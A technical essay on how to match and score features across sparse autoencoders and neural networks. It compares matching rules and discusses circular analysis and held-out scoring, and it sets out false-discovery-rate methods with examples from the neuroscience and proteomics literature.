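When the threshold is high and the dictionaries are the same size, the choice between one-to-one and many-to-one matching can make very little difference. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained 96 SAEs on the activations of one layer of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features and was trained on the same billion tokens in the same order, so the SAEs differed only in their starting values. For each feature in one SAE, the researchers used many-to-one matching to count how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7.

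The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of them, and 10% in at most 5%. When the researchers used Hungarian matching, which is one-to-one, instead of taking each feature's best match, the overlap between the two sets of matched features (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.978. If a feature's one-to-one partner passes the threshold, its best match must pass too, so one-to-one matching can only remove features from the set, and here it removed about 2%.

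A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance in 768 dimensions. The study also trained SAEs with different seeds on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of features that reliably reappeared fell sharply over a wide range of thresholds. These SAEs were all trained on the same random network, so the result doesn't show how well features of two different random networks would match by their activations.

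As a group, the features that rarely reappear span a subspace that is similar from seed to seed, so they aren't simply noise. Their effective rank (a measure of how many dimensions they use) is 59% to 65% of the full width. Different SAEs seem to divide this subspace among their features differently. Because the subspace has more than 450 dimensions, random directions within it would have a best cosine of only about 0.18, far too low to count as matches. Every rule that pairs single features therefore counts these features as missing, even though the other SAE covers a similar subspace.

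The researchers reproduced this in synthetic data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

Comparisons between SAE designs can also be robust to how features are matched. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) computed two optimal one-to-one assignments for dictionaries of an image model, one from decoder cosines and one from how strongly features respond to 50,000 images. Both gave the same ranking of SAE designs, although the scores changed. For one design, the average decoder cosine was 0.694 with the assignment based on decoder cosines and 0.644 with the one based on image responses.

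### Split features, duplicates and unequal sizes

The rules give different results when the two networks divide the same content into different numbers of units. Suppose A has two features with perpendicular decoder directions and B has merged them into one feature that points halfway between them. The merged feature has a cosine of 0.71 with each. At a threshold of 0.7, both of A's features have a match under many-to-one matching, but only one does under one-to-one matching. If B had merged three perpendicular features, the cosines would be 0.58 and none would match under any rule.

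A feature in A can also be split into several features in B that fire on different tokens but share its decoder direction. Each part then has a decoder cosine of 1 with A's feature, but Suvorikova and colleagues show that its activation similarity is only the square root of its share of the total squared activation. This similarity is 0.71 for each of two equal parts, and 0.89 and 0.45 for an 80/20 split. One-to-one matching would pair A's feature with one part and match the other parts to unrelated features.

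Soft matching can represent the split directly, especially if the weights reflect how active each feature is, as in the transport plan of Suvorikova and colleagues. If we compare only these features, each part receives exactly its share of the original feature's weight. In a full dictionary, the matching must also assign weight to other features, so the shares can change.

Duplicates have the opposite effect on many-to-one matching. Suppose A has 200 features, of which 100 are near-copies of one another and 100 have no counterpart in B. If B contains the copied feature once, the match rate is 50% under many-to-one matching and 0.5% under one-to-one matching. A has 101 distinct features and shares one of them with B, so the one-to-one rate is a much better measure of how much the dictionaries have in common.

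If the dictionaries differ in size, one-to-one matching limits the match rate of the larger one. A dictionary of 4,096 features can match at most 12.5% of the features in a dictionary of 32,768, even if each of its own features has a perfect counterpart. Many-to-one matching from the smaller side can make a wide network look similar to small networks that are unrelated to each other. Khosla and Williams illustrate this with two networks of three units each that have nothing in common and a third network with six units. Many-to-one matching gives the small networks a similarity of 0 to each other but 1 to the large one. If the large network consists of copies of all six units and different units don't overlap, soft matching gives each small network a similarity of 0.5 to the large one, because half of the large network's weight has no good partner.

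Soft matching also gives somewhat lower chance-level scores than one-to-one matching when the two sets differ in size, because its average similarity can't exceed the average best match from either side. For 4,096 and 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the limit is about 0.130, while one-to-one matching gives about 0.148.

The matching rule can change a comparison's conclusion. Suvorikova and colleagues asked whether small SAEs with different seeds disagree more on stories about families than on stories about animals. The difference was 15 standard errors from zero with soft matching weighted by activity, 6.9 with the share of features that have a close nearest neighbour, and 1.1 with the Hungarian algorithm. These methods measure different quantities, so the one that gives the largest number isn't necessarily the best.

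A paper that uses the Hungarian algorithm may still report many-to-one match rates. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses it to pair features, but its "fraction paired" is the share of features whose similarity to their best match exceeds 0.7, even if several features share that match. Its stricter measure, "shared features", counts a feature only if one-to-one matching by encoder and by decoder gives it the same partner, with both similarities above 0.7.

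### The pruning study

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, study how pruning a language model (setting some of its weights to zero) changes dictionary features. They define three match rates for decoder directions: many-to-one, greedy one-to-one and mutual nearest neighbours. Their main results use mutual nearest neighbours with a cosine of at least 0.7, because they consider this the most conservative rule. It always gives the lowest match rate of the three, but at this threshold all three would have a chance level of practically zero in a space with over a thousand well-used dimensions.

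Two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds matched on only 1.1% to 3.9% of features, compared with 75% in the GPT-2 study and 42% in Paulo and Belrose. Without the many-to-one rate, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the matching rule, but the 2% difference between rules in the GPT-2 study suggests that the rule explains little of it. The amount of training data is a more likely cause, since these SAEs learned from 1.5 million tokens instead of a billion.

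Borobia and colleagues compared an SAE of the original model with one of a lightly pruned model and found that 50% to 80% of features matched. They note that this is 18 to 29 times the rate between SAEs of the same model trained with different seeds, and conclude that it reflects real effects of pruning. But all else being equal, two SAEs of the same model should match at least as well as SAEs of two different models. The SAEs in the pruning comparison probably matched more often because they started from the same random values. Borobia and colleagues report using seed 0 as the reference for these comparisons, which fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

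A shared start could also explain the paper's most surprising result, that rare features survive pruning better than frequent ones. In Gemma 3 1B with the smallest 30% of weights removed, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived but only 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. Rare features receive fewer updates during training, so they may have stayed closer to the starting values both SAEs shared. Matching the original model's SAE from one seed with the pruned model's SAE from a different seed would test this. No matching rule can correct for a shared start, because it creates real similarity between correctly paired features.

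### Which claim each rule supports

Many-to-one matching can support the claim that B contains something similar to most of A's units. Claiming that the two networks have the same units requires the match rate in both directions. Reporting how many different units of B are matched also helps, since a high match rate with few distinct partners suggests hubs or duplicates.

Optimal one-to-one assignment is better for comparing two whole dictionaries of the same size, because it counts a duplicated feature only as many times as it appears in both. It is weaker evidence that a particular pair corresponds, since two units may be paired only because their best matches were assigned to other units. Greedy matching is more reliable for the strongest pairs and takes less compute, but the last pairs it forms can be very poor matches.

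Mutual nearest neighbours are the natural choice for supporting a claim that neuron 17 in one model is the counterpart of neuron 305 in another, provided their similarity also exceeds a threshold above chance. This method misses real counterparts when either network has near-copies of a neuron, so finding few matches doesn't show that the networks share little. Soft matching can support the claim that several units in one network together cover a unit in the other, but a large share of the matching weight between two units doesn't show that they do the same thing.

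## Choosing and scoring matches on the same data

Whichever rule they use to match units, researchers usually report the same similarity they used to choose the match. Each measured correlation is the true correlation plus sampling noise. Choosing the highest value favours candidates whose noise happens to be positive, so the reported similarity includes that noise. Statisticians call using the same data twice in this way circular analysis, or double dipping.

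Suppose 1,000 candidates each have a true correlation of 0.3 with a unit. Measuring the correlations on about 330 independent samples adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, which we assume is independent across candidates. The largest of 1,000 such noise values averages 3.24 standard deviations, so the best candidate has a measured correlation of about $0.3 + 3.24\cdot 0.05 = 0.46$. If we keep that candidate and measure the pair again on new text, the correlation averages 0.3 because the new noise averages zero. Measuring chosen pairs on separate data is called *held-out scoring*.

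Subtracting a shuffled-input baseline does not reliably correct the score. In this example, the baseline would be about 0.18 and the difference 0.28, which is nearly right. But if one candidate has a true correlation of 0.8 and the other 999 have 0.3, the search almost always picks the 0.8 candidate, whose measured correlation averages 0.8 and needs no correction. Subtracting 0.18 would give 0.62, which is far too low.

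### When the inflation disappears

Real candidates usually lie between these two extremes. If their true correlations are normally distributed with standard deviation $\tau$ and the noise has standard deviation $s$, the measured correlations have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}$. On average, noise accounts for a share $s^2/(\tau^2+s^2)$ of how far any candidate lies above the mean. For the best of $M$ candidates, which lies $z$ standard deviations above the mean, the average inflation is therefore

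$$\frac{z\,s^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}$$

The table gives this inflation for 1,000 candidates. Noise of 0.01 corresponds to roughly 8,000 independent samples.

| Spread of true correlations | Noise of 0.05 | Noise of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.162 | 0.032 |
| 0.05 | 0.115 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 0.072 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 0.039 | 0.002 |

With many effective samples, reusing the data hardly matters unless the candidates are nearly tied. Even then, it matters less if the candidates are near-copies of each other, because they share most of their noise.

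Near ties just below the threshold can greatly inflate a match rate. Suppose every unit has ten candidates with a true correlation of 0.65, the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.7. The best measured correlation passes for 82% of units, although no true correlation does. Scoring the chosen candidates on held-out data reduces this to 16%, which is due to noise in the new measurement.

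Rare features are the other difficult case. In the earlier example of features that each fire once in a million tokens, a dictionary of 32,768 features had about a thousand perfect matches by chance. Almost none of these pairs would fire together again in another million tokens, so held-out scoring removes false matches that no threshold could. But a feature this rare doesn't fire at all in about 37% of samples of a million tokens, so many real matches get no score either.

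### The debate in neuroscience

Neuroscientists argued about this problem in 2009. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues examined all 134 brain-imaging studies using functional MRI (fMRI) that five leading journals published in 2008. In 57 of them, at least one analysis selected data and then tested the selection on the same data, in a way that could bias the result. Another 20 gave too little detail to tell.

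To show how large the effect can be, they tried to work out from brain scans which kind of object people were looking at and which of two questions they were answering about it. They first used all the scans to pick voxels that responded differently between conditions, and only then divided the scans into training and test halves. Accuracy was above 90% for both the object and the question, where guessing gives 50%. But random numbers in place of the scans gave equivalent results, because the test half had already been used to pick the voxels. When they picked the voxels without using the test data, accuracy on random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, they could no longer decode the question, and accuracy for the object fell to about 75%.

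Selection can also distort the measured response of a real brain region. In a second example, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D, and selected voxels by the difference between A and D. The region then seemed to respond more to A than to B, and a test at the 5% level found this false difference in 20 of 100 simulations. Likewise, the measured similarity of two units can be inflated even when they are real counterparts.

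Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, questioned correlations that seemed too high to be true. If a personality test has a reliability of 0.8 and a brain measurement has a reliability of 0.7, even a perfect underlying relationship should give a correlation of only about 0.74. Many published values were higher. Vul and colleagues sent out survey questions about 55 articles and received answers about 53. In 28 of these, the researchers had chosen voxels by their correlation with the personality measure and then reported that correlation from the same data.

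The replies disagreed less about whether the bias existed than about its cause and importance. Yarkoni (2009) agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated, but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. With 20 people, a correlation must reach 0.68 to be significant at the 0.001 level, so any significant correlation is at least that high, even if the true value is 0.3. With 1,000 people, the cutoff is only about 0.10. *Discussion of "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion"* (2009) pointed out that this is ordinary selection bias, neither new nor unique to fMRI. According to Discover's *The Voodoo Strikes Back*, Vul and colleagues then distinguished reuse of data, which was common but probably less serious, from a rarer error that nearly invalidated a result.

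Yarkoni's point also applies to matching. Choosing and scoring matches on the same data does little harm if a study has 100 million tokens and most of its units fire often, but held-out scoring is much more important if it has only a few hundred documents.

### Splitting the text

A sound procedure for matching units would be:

1. Remove duplicate documents and divide the rest at random into a selection set and a scoring set.
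2. Use only the selection set to decide which units are active enough to include, which layers to compare, which similarity measure and threshold to use, and which partner each unit gets.
3. Measure each chosen pair once on the scoring set, without changing any of these decisions.
4. Report the similarities from both sets, and how many units fired too rarely in the scoring set to get a score.
5. If data are scarce, swap the two sets and repeat everything from step 2.

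The data for choosing matches and the data for scoring them have to come from different documents. Suppose two unrelated features each fire on ten consecutive tokens in the same article, and the two runs overlap on eight. If the researcher assigns tokens to the two sets at random, each set gets about five firings of each feature, with about four on shared tokens. The correlation is about 0.8 in both sets, so the held-out score wrongly seems to confirm the match. If the researcher splits by document, the whole overlap falls in one set and can't raise the correlation in the other.

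Swapping the sets is a simple form of cross-validation, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that the selection must be repeated in each fold. Choosing the partners once from all the text and then averaging their similarity over several parts of it would again score the matches on data used to choose them.

Dividing units into groups is also a form of selection. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* gives the example of neurons split by their activity before a treatment. After the treatment, the low group seems to have become more active, although the population as a whole hasn't changed. A researcher who picks the best-matched units at one training checkpoint could likewise see their similarity fall at the next, just because some of them scored high by chance at the first.

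Scoring on held-out data also lowers the chance level when responses are unrelated, because each chosen pair gets a single new score rather than the highest score among many candidates. For 98,304 candidates and 1,000 independent samples, the best chance correlation was about 0.13. On 1,000 new samples, the chosen pairs' correlations would average zero and typically be about 0.03 in size.

If the measurements are unbiased, the selection score on average overestimates the best candidate's true similarity, and the held-out score underestimates it because the search sometimes picks the wrong candidate. If the two scores are close, neither error can be large. A wide gap indicates that noise strongly influenced which partners were chosen.

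Held-out scoring, like using more text, does not remove similarity that comes from shared structure. In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, Rubinov (2023) uses "circular" for a related problem, in which researchers present known structure as a new discovery because they haven't tested it against a model that already includes that structure. He estimates that this has affected more than three thousand studies. Random-rotation baselines and untrained networks address this problem.

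### Fitted rotations and linear maps

Some comparisons first fit a map from one network's activation space to the other's. A rotation chosen to make two networks agree can adapt to noise, unlike a random rotation used as a baseline, which isn't fitted to anything. Kriegeskorte and colleagues describe weighting data as a continuous form of selection. They note that in a space with 100 dimensions, a flat boundary can perfectly separate 100 data points into two groups even if both groups come from the same distribution.

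If we fit a linear map to predict a neuron from $d$ unrelated neurons on $n$ independent samples, overfitting alone lets it explain, on average, $d/(n-1)$ of the neuron's variance on those samples. With 512 neurons and 2,048 samples, that is about 0.25, so the predicted and real activations have a correlation of about 0.5. On new text, the correlation would be zero.

A rotation has about half as many free parameters as a general linear map, but it still overfits. The usual method, orthogonal Procrustes, finds the rotation that brings one table of activations closest to another. For two unrelated networks with evenly spread activations, the average correlation between corresponding coordinates after fitting is about $0.85\sqrt{d/n}$ when the number of independent tokens $n$ is much larger than the number of dimensions $d$. With 512 dimensions, this gives 0.08 for 65,536 independent tokens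 and about 0.4 for 2,048. A sample of 256 sequences of 256 tokens contains 65,536 tokens but could easily be equivalent to only 2,048 independent ones. The rotation should therefore be fitted on the selection set, and any score that depends on it should be computed on the scoring set.

In the LessWrong post *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann (2026) presents the results of *Polymorphism Is Rotation* as a warning about decoder cosines. He trained separate SAEs on nine copies of Pythia-70m with different random seeds. In the middle layers, about 98% of features had a match with a cosine above 0.5, and the best cosine averaged 0.91 to 0.93. But when he applied one copy's SAE to another copy's activations, the explained variance averaged between −2.11 and 0.75, depending on the layer. A negative value means the SAE's reconstruction was worse than always predicting the average activation.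 With a fitted rotation, the explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

McCann worked alone and tested only Pythia-70m and a much smaller model trained on bracket matching, but he fixed his thresholds in advance and released his code. The failure without a rotation is convincing. The recovery with one is less clear, because McCann fit the rotation on a single batch of activations. Unless he scored the SAE on a different batch, some of the recovery may come from overfitting.

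A larger problem is that reconstruction doesn't require matching features. In the small model, the SAE explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. It explained 97.6% to 99.0% of the variance of real activations from another copy after rotation. A rotation that only lined up the main axes of variation could therefore produce most of the recovery. Comparing the activations of individual features is a better test, and in Pythia-70m their average correlation after rotation was only 0.25 to 0.44.

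McCann also finds that the fitted rotations look like random draws from all possible rotations, which is hard to reconcile with the high decoder cosines. If two activation spaces differ by a random rotation, the decoder directions of SAEs trained on them should be unrelated, and the best cosine among 4,096 candidates in 512 dimensions would be about 0.16. As in the pruning study, the SAEs may have shared their random starting values and stayed close to them, since they trained on only 65,536 tokens. The random-looking rotations aren't evidence of shared features either, because a rotation fitted to two unrelated sets of evenly spread noise would also be random.

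### Pairing by activations and scoring by geometry

The post lists the study by Lan and colleagues among those that report high decoder cosines, but its main experiments use a different method, which avoids the simplest form of double dipping. Lan and colleagues pair each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations correlate most with its own, over 22,500 to 30,000 tokens for most models. Then, using only the decoder directions, they test whether the paired features are arranged similarly in the two dictionaries.

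They measure this with singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA). SVCCA reduces each dictionary to its main axes, finds the combinations of those axes that correlate most strongly across the matched pairs, and averages the correlations. RSA calculates the distances between features within each dictionary and checks whether features that are far apart in one have counterparts that are far apart in the other.

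SVCCA between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B is 0.70 for the chosen pairs and 0.009 for random pairs. RSA is 0.195 for the chosen pairs and 0.0004 for random pairs.

The random baseline doesn't repeat the search for correlated partners, but this matters little here because the search doesn't use the decoder directions. If the two models' responses were unrelated, the search would return arbitrary pairs, and their geometry would agree no better than that of random pairs. Noise in the activations can therefore produce wrong matches, but it can't raise the score by itself.

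The choice of filter is less independent of the score. Lan and colleagues remove pairs whose strongest tokens are punctuation, spaces or similar, and keep only pairs that share at least one keyword among their top five tokens. They also remove cases where several features have the same partner. Typically about 20% of pairs remain. They report that removing the punctuation-like pairs raised the scores significantly. If this was a reason for using the filter, they chose it partly based on the scores they report. Choosing the filter on one pair of models and reporting the results on others would avoid this.

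Random pairing also removes the broad similarity between the two dictionaries, along with the link between individual counterparts. If the search wrongly paired "Monday" with "Tuesday" and "anger" with "fear", the broad arrangement of the two dictionaries would still agree much better than under random pairing. Lan and colleagues partly address this by shuffling pairs within a single topic. For 24 emotion features in two Pythia models, SVCCA is 0.83 for the chosen pairs and 0.15 after shuffling. For 21 country features in two Gemma models, it is 0.39 for the chosen pairs and 0.17 after shuffling, and the difference isn't significant ($p = 0.07$).

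These shuffled scores suggest that SVCCA used only one main axis from each dictionary, and so compared very little of the geometry. The correlation between two unrelated lists of $n$ numbers averages about $0.8/\sqrt{n}$ in absolute value, which is 0.16 for 24 features and 0.05 for 228. The shuffled scores in the Pythia comparison are close to these values, at 0.15 and 0.05. If SVCCA had averaged over two or more fitted combinations, the score for 228 features should have been at least 0.08. Using only one axis would also explain why the scores from RSA, which uses all the distances, are so much lower.

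A single axis could just reflect how often features fire, since correlated features tend to fire at similar rates. Randomly pairing features that fire equally often would be a better baseline for ruling this out.

### Scoring by what a feature does

A researcher can also choose partners by their weights and score them by their effect on the model. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) does this for DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into vectors. Li uses decoder cosine to match features one-to-one between SAEs that differ only in their random seed. Li then removes a feature's contribution from one layer, separately removes its partner's, and compares the resulting changes in the model's output.

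If $\delta$ is the change from removing the first feature and $\delta'$ the change from removing its partner, the output error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}$$

with the sums taken over a set of images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, a limit that Li fixed before the main experiments. To pass, the two changes need a cosine of at least 0.87.

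Of the 2,560 matched pairs in each of three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, 304 (12%), 1,057 (41%) and 1,790 (70%) passed. The images used for scoring had not been used to train the SAEs, and the matching used no images. On another 500 new images, 316, 1,045 and 1,783 pairs passed, so luck in the choice of images explains very little of the result.

The test is much stricter than a decoder cosine of 0.7. In the first setting, 512 pairs had both decoder and encoder cosines above 0.7, but 208 of them failed. At the layer where the features are removed, the same kind of error equals

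$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine of the two features' activations, and $r$ is the size of the partner's activations relative to the first feature's. With a decoder cosine of 0.7, this error is at least 0.51 even if the features always fire together. Li also made copies of SAEs that kept every decoder direction but changed which feature fired when. All of these pairs had a decoder cosine of 1, and none of the 640 passed.

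None of the 3,200 pairs passed in any setting when the second SAE had random decoder directions. This is a weak control, because the best random direction would have a cosine of only about 0.14 with the feature, which would make an error below 0.25 practically impossible. Shuffling the partners among trained features also gave no passes in 4,608 pairs, probably for the same reason. Testing each feature's second-best match would better show whether the output test can distinguish a counterpart from a merely similar feature.

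Li then looked for pairs that agree at the edited layer but affect the output differently. Eight pairs showed a mismatch between the two tests, always in the same direction, on both halves of two separate image sets. Only one of the eight still showed the mismatch on a third set of 250 images.

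## Thresholds and false discovery rates for thousands of matches

Most studies of dictionary features count a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 as a match, and they usually take this threshold from an earlier paper. An early use was in *Stitching SAEs of Different Sizes* (Bussmann, Leask and colleagues, 2024), which studied what a larger dictionary adds to a smaller one rather than comparing random seeds. They added the features of a 1,536-feature SAE, one at a time, to a 768-feature SAE of the same GPT-2 layer and checked whether the reconstruction error fell.

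Of the 657 features whose best cosine was at most 0.7, 628 lowered the error, so they added something new. Of the 879 above 0.7, 598 raised the error because the smaller SAE already covered what they represent, but the other 281 still lowered it. Bussmann and colleagues describe 0.7 as "chosen somewhat arbitrarily", but it is roughly where most features switch from lowering the error to raising it. It is also close to the cosine of 45 degrees (0.71), the angle halfway between parallel and perpendicular.

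The later paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, repeated the test on SAEs for a different model, Gemma 2 2B, and got a threshold of 0.4 rather than 0.7.

Paulo and Belrose used 0.7 for a different reason. The cosines between their matched features form two peaks, one high and one low, and 0.7 separates them. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* later took the number from the stitching work, and Lim and colleagues took it from *Unstable Features*. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) take it from Paulo and Belrose. They also apply it to correlations of activations, where 0.7 doesn't necessarily mean the same thing.

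None of these reasons is about chance. Among random directions in 768 dimensions, a threshold of 0.3 would already exclude practically every chance match. The 0.7 threshold is a judgement about how similar two features should be before they count as the same. The rest of the definition of a match matters just as much. In one experiment on images of handwritten digits, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* found that 48% of features had a best match above 0.7, but only 1.7% met the stricter rule that the encoder and decoder must agree on the partner. Gurnee and colleagues' cutoff of 0.5 for excess correlation is also a judgement.

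### A p-value for each best match

An alternative is to let the null set the threshold. A p-value is the probability of a best match at least as high as the observed one if the null is true. Suppose a researcher shuffles the inputs $B$ times and repeats the whole search each time. If unit $i$ has a best match of $m_i$ under the real pairing and $m_i^{(b)}$ in shuffle $b$, its p-value is

$$p_i = \frac{1 + \#\{b : m_i^{(b)} \ge m_i\}}{B+1}$$

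The added 1 counts the real pairing as one of the possible pairings, so the p-value is never zero. The p-value already accounts for the search over candidates because each $m_i^{(b)}$ is itself the best of all candidates.

A p-value cutoff of 0.05 doesn't account for testing thousands of units. If none of 98,304 neurons has a counterpart, about 4,900 of them will have a p-value below 0.05. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of units, which lowers the cutoff to about $5\times10^{-7}$. With $B$ shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so reaching that cutoff takes about two million shuffles. The Rosetta Neuron study used three shuffles, so no single neuron could have a p-value below 0.25.

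Pooling the null values of all units greatly lowers the smallest p-value that a given number of shuffles can produce. Three shuffles of 98,304 neurons give 294,912 null maxima, and comparing each neuron with all of them allows p-values as low as $3\times10^{-6}$. But pooling assumes that every unit has the same chance distribution, which is true for random directions in a fixed space but badly wrong for activations that differ in how often they are nonzero.

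Suppose 1% of units are rare features whose best chance correlation is usually about 0.1, while the other 99% almost never exceed 0.005 by chance. A rare feature with a correlation of 0.1 and a frequent feature with a correlation of 0.02 both get a pooled p-value of about 0.01, although chance would usually produce the first correlation and almost never the second. Pooling therefore creates false matches among rare features and hides real ones among frequent features. Pooling only units that fire about equally often reduces both errors.

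### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on ten units

Bonferroni's correction limits the probability of even one false match. For a match rate, it is usually enough to limit the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of declared matches that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this in three steps:

1. Sort the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest rank $k$ whose p-value is at most $qk/M$, where $q$ is the chosen FDR.
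3. Declare the units at ranks 1 to $k$ matched.

Here are ten invented units with $q = 0.05$. The last column belongs to a stricter procedure for dependent units.

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Benjamini–Yekutieli limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
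| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.090 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.240 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.520 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.810 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |

The fifth p-value is the last one within its Benjamini–Hochberg limit, so five units count as matches. These include the unit at rank 3, even though its p-value is above the limit for that rank. Without correction, six units would pass at 0.05. Bonferroni's limit of 0.005 would leave two.

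The procedure can be understood as estimating the share of matches that are false. If no unit had a counterpart, about $Mt$ units would have a p-value below $t$ by chance. With ten units and $t = 0.024$, that is 0.24 units. Five units have p-values at or below 0.024, so the estimated share of false matches is $0.24/5 = 4.8\%$, just under the target.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure also needs far fewer shuffles than Bonferroni's correction when many units match. To declare matches for $k$ of $M$ units, it requires their p-values to be at most $qk/M$. With 98,304 neurons and $q = 0.05$, that takes about 2,000 shuffles if 1% of the neurons have clear counterparts and only 39 if half of them do.

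### Dependent units

The 5% guarantee holds if the p-values are independent or have certain forms of positive dependence. Neurons in a layer are not independent, and it is hard to prove that the dependence between their best matches takes one of these forms. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure works under any dependence. It divides each limit by $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1M$. For the ten units in the table, the divisor is 2.93 and only one match remains. For 98,304 neurons, the divisor is 12.1, so a nominal 5% becomes 0.4%.

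Dependence also means that the proportion of false matches in a single study can be far from the FDR. In the extreme case where all 98,304 neurons are near-copies of one neuron that has no counterpart, they all get the same p-value, so the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure declares no matches in 95% of studies and 98,304 false ones in the remaining 5%. The FDR is 5%, but only as an average over hypothetical repeated studies.

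If a single false match would undermine the claim, for example because a paper presents one pair of neurons in detail, the more appropriate measure is the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false match anywhere. The Westfall–Young method uses the shuffles to control this rate. The researcher records the largest similarity in the whole table for each shuffle, then sets the threshold for every unit at the value that 5% of these maxima exceed. Because the shuffles preserve the correlations between neurons, the threshold accounts for them without a worst-case correction.

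The largest similarity from each shuffle goes into one distribution for all units, so a few hundred shuffles give a usable threshold. For two sets of 98,304 independent, normally distributed neurons and 1,000 independent samples, the threshold would be about 0.21, while the best chance match of a single neuron is about 0.13. However, the units whose chance similarities vary most determine the threshold for all units. If the table includes features that fire only once, two of them will probably fire on the same sample in any given shuffle, and the threshold will be 1. Using the smallest p-value in each shuffle instead of the largest similarity solves this problem but requires many more shuffles.

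### Estimating the null from the real matches

Efron's empirical null uses the observed matches, rather than shuffling, to estimate how unrelated units behave. It converts each p-value to a z-score, the number of standard deviations at which a normal variable would have that p-value. If the null used to compute the p-values were right and few units had counterparts, most z-scores would follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the bulk of the z-score histogram has a different centre or width, the method fits a normal curve to that bulk and uses it as the null.

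Suppose the bulk of the z-scores has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.8, perhaps because the shuffle did not preserve the dependence between neighbouring tokens. About 2,000 of 98,304 unmatched neurons would have a z-score above 4 under the fitted null, compared with about 3 under the original null.

The method assumes that the bulk consists of unmatched units. That may be reasonable for neurons in language models, where only a few percent count as universal. The assumption would fail for two dictionaries in which most features have close counterparts, because the curve would then be fitted to real matches, which would be mistaken for chance. The fitted null also includes any similarity that all units share, so a significant unit is one that matches better than a typical unit. Paulo and Belrose use the gap between two peaks, which is an informal version of the same idea.

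### Counting matches to decoys

Proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, has a similar search problem. A mass spectrometer produces a spectrum for each protein fragment, and software searches a huge database of known sequences for the closest match. There is always a closest match, even if the right sequence isn't in the database. Researchers therefore add decoys, which are reversed or scrambled sequences that shouldn't occur in the sample. Any match to a decoy must be false, so researchers can use the number of decoy matches to estimate how many of the other matches are false.

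For neural networks, shuffled units can serve as decoys. Suppose 5,000 units have a best match above the threshold under the real pairing, and 50 do after shuffling. The estimated FDR is

$$\frac{50}{5{,}000} = 1\%$$

This estimate is simple and needs no p-values, but it depends on several assumptions:

- Unmatched units must be as likely to pass the threshold with real candidates as with shuffled ones. If both networks react to the first token of each document and the shuffle moves that token, the real search will produce more false matches than the decoys suggest.
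- Both searches must use the same candidates, matching rule and filters.
- The count of 50 must be reasonably precise. Independent matches would vary by about 7 from one shuffle to the next. If they came in groups of ten near-copies, they would vary by about 22.

The estimate is also somewhat too high when many units have counterparts. If half of a network's 10,000 units have real matches, only the other half can produce false ones, so the number of false matches is closer to 25 than to 50.

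Another version of the method searches the real and shuffled candidates (decoys) together. The best match for a unit without a counterpart is then a decoy about half the time, so the number of units matched to decoys estimates the number falsely matched to real units. Each unit is compared with its own decoys, so rare and frequent features no longer need the same null distribution.

An FDR of 1% applies to the whole set of matches, and those near the threshold are usually much less reliable. If 100 of the 5,000 matches in the real data and 40 of the 50 in the shuffled data lie just above the threshold, about 40% of those 100 matches are false.

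The type of decoy determines what "false" means. Suppose the researcher replaces the shuffled units with random mixtures of the other layer's neurons, and 1,500 units match a decoy above the same threshold. The ratio rises from 1% to 30%, although the 5,000 real matches are the same. Nearly all of these matches reflect something the networks share, but for many of them a random mixture could have scored as high as the matched neuron.

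Lim and colleagues ran a similar check on decoder directions by randomly rotating the partner dictionary. No rotated pair reached 0.7, while about 5,260 of 8,192 features in one SAE had a match in both of the other seeds. Adding one to the decoy count to avoid an estimate of zero gives an estimated FDR of 0.02%. But the rotation also moves any axes that both dictionaries use heavily, so this check shows only that the matches aren't coincidences between randomly placed dictionaries.

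### Significant correlations can be tiny

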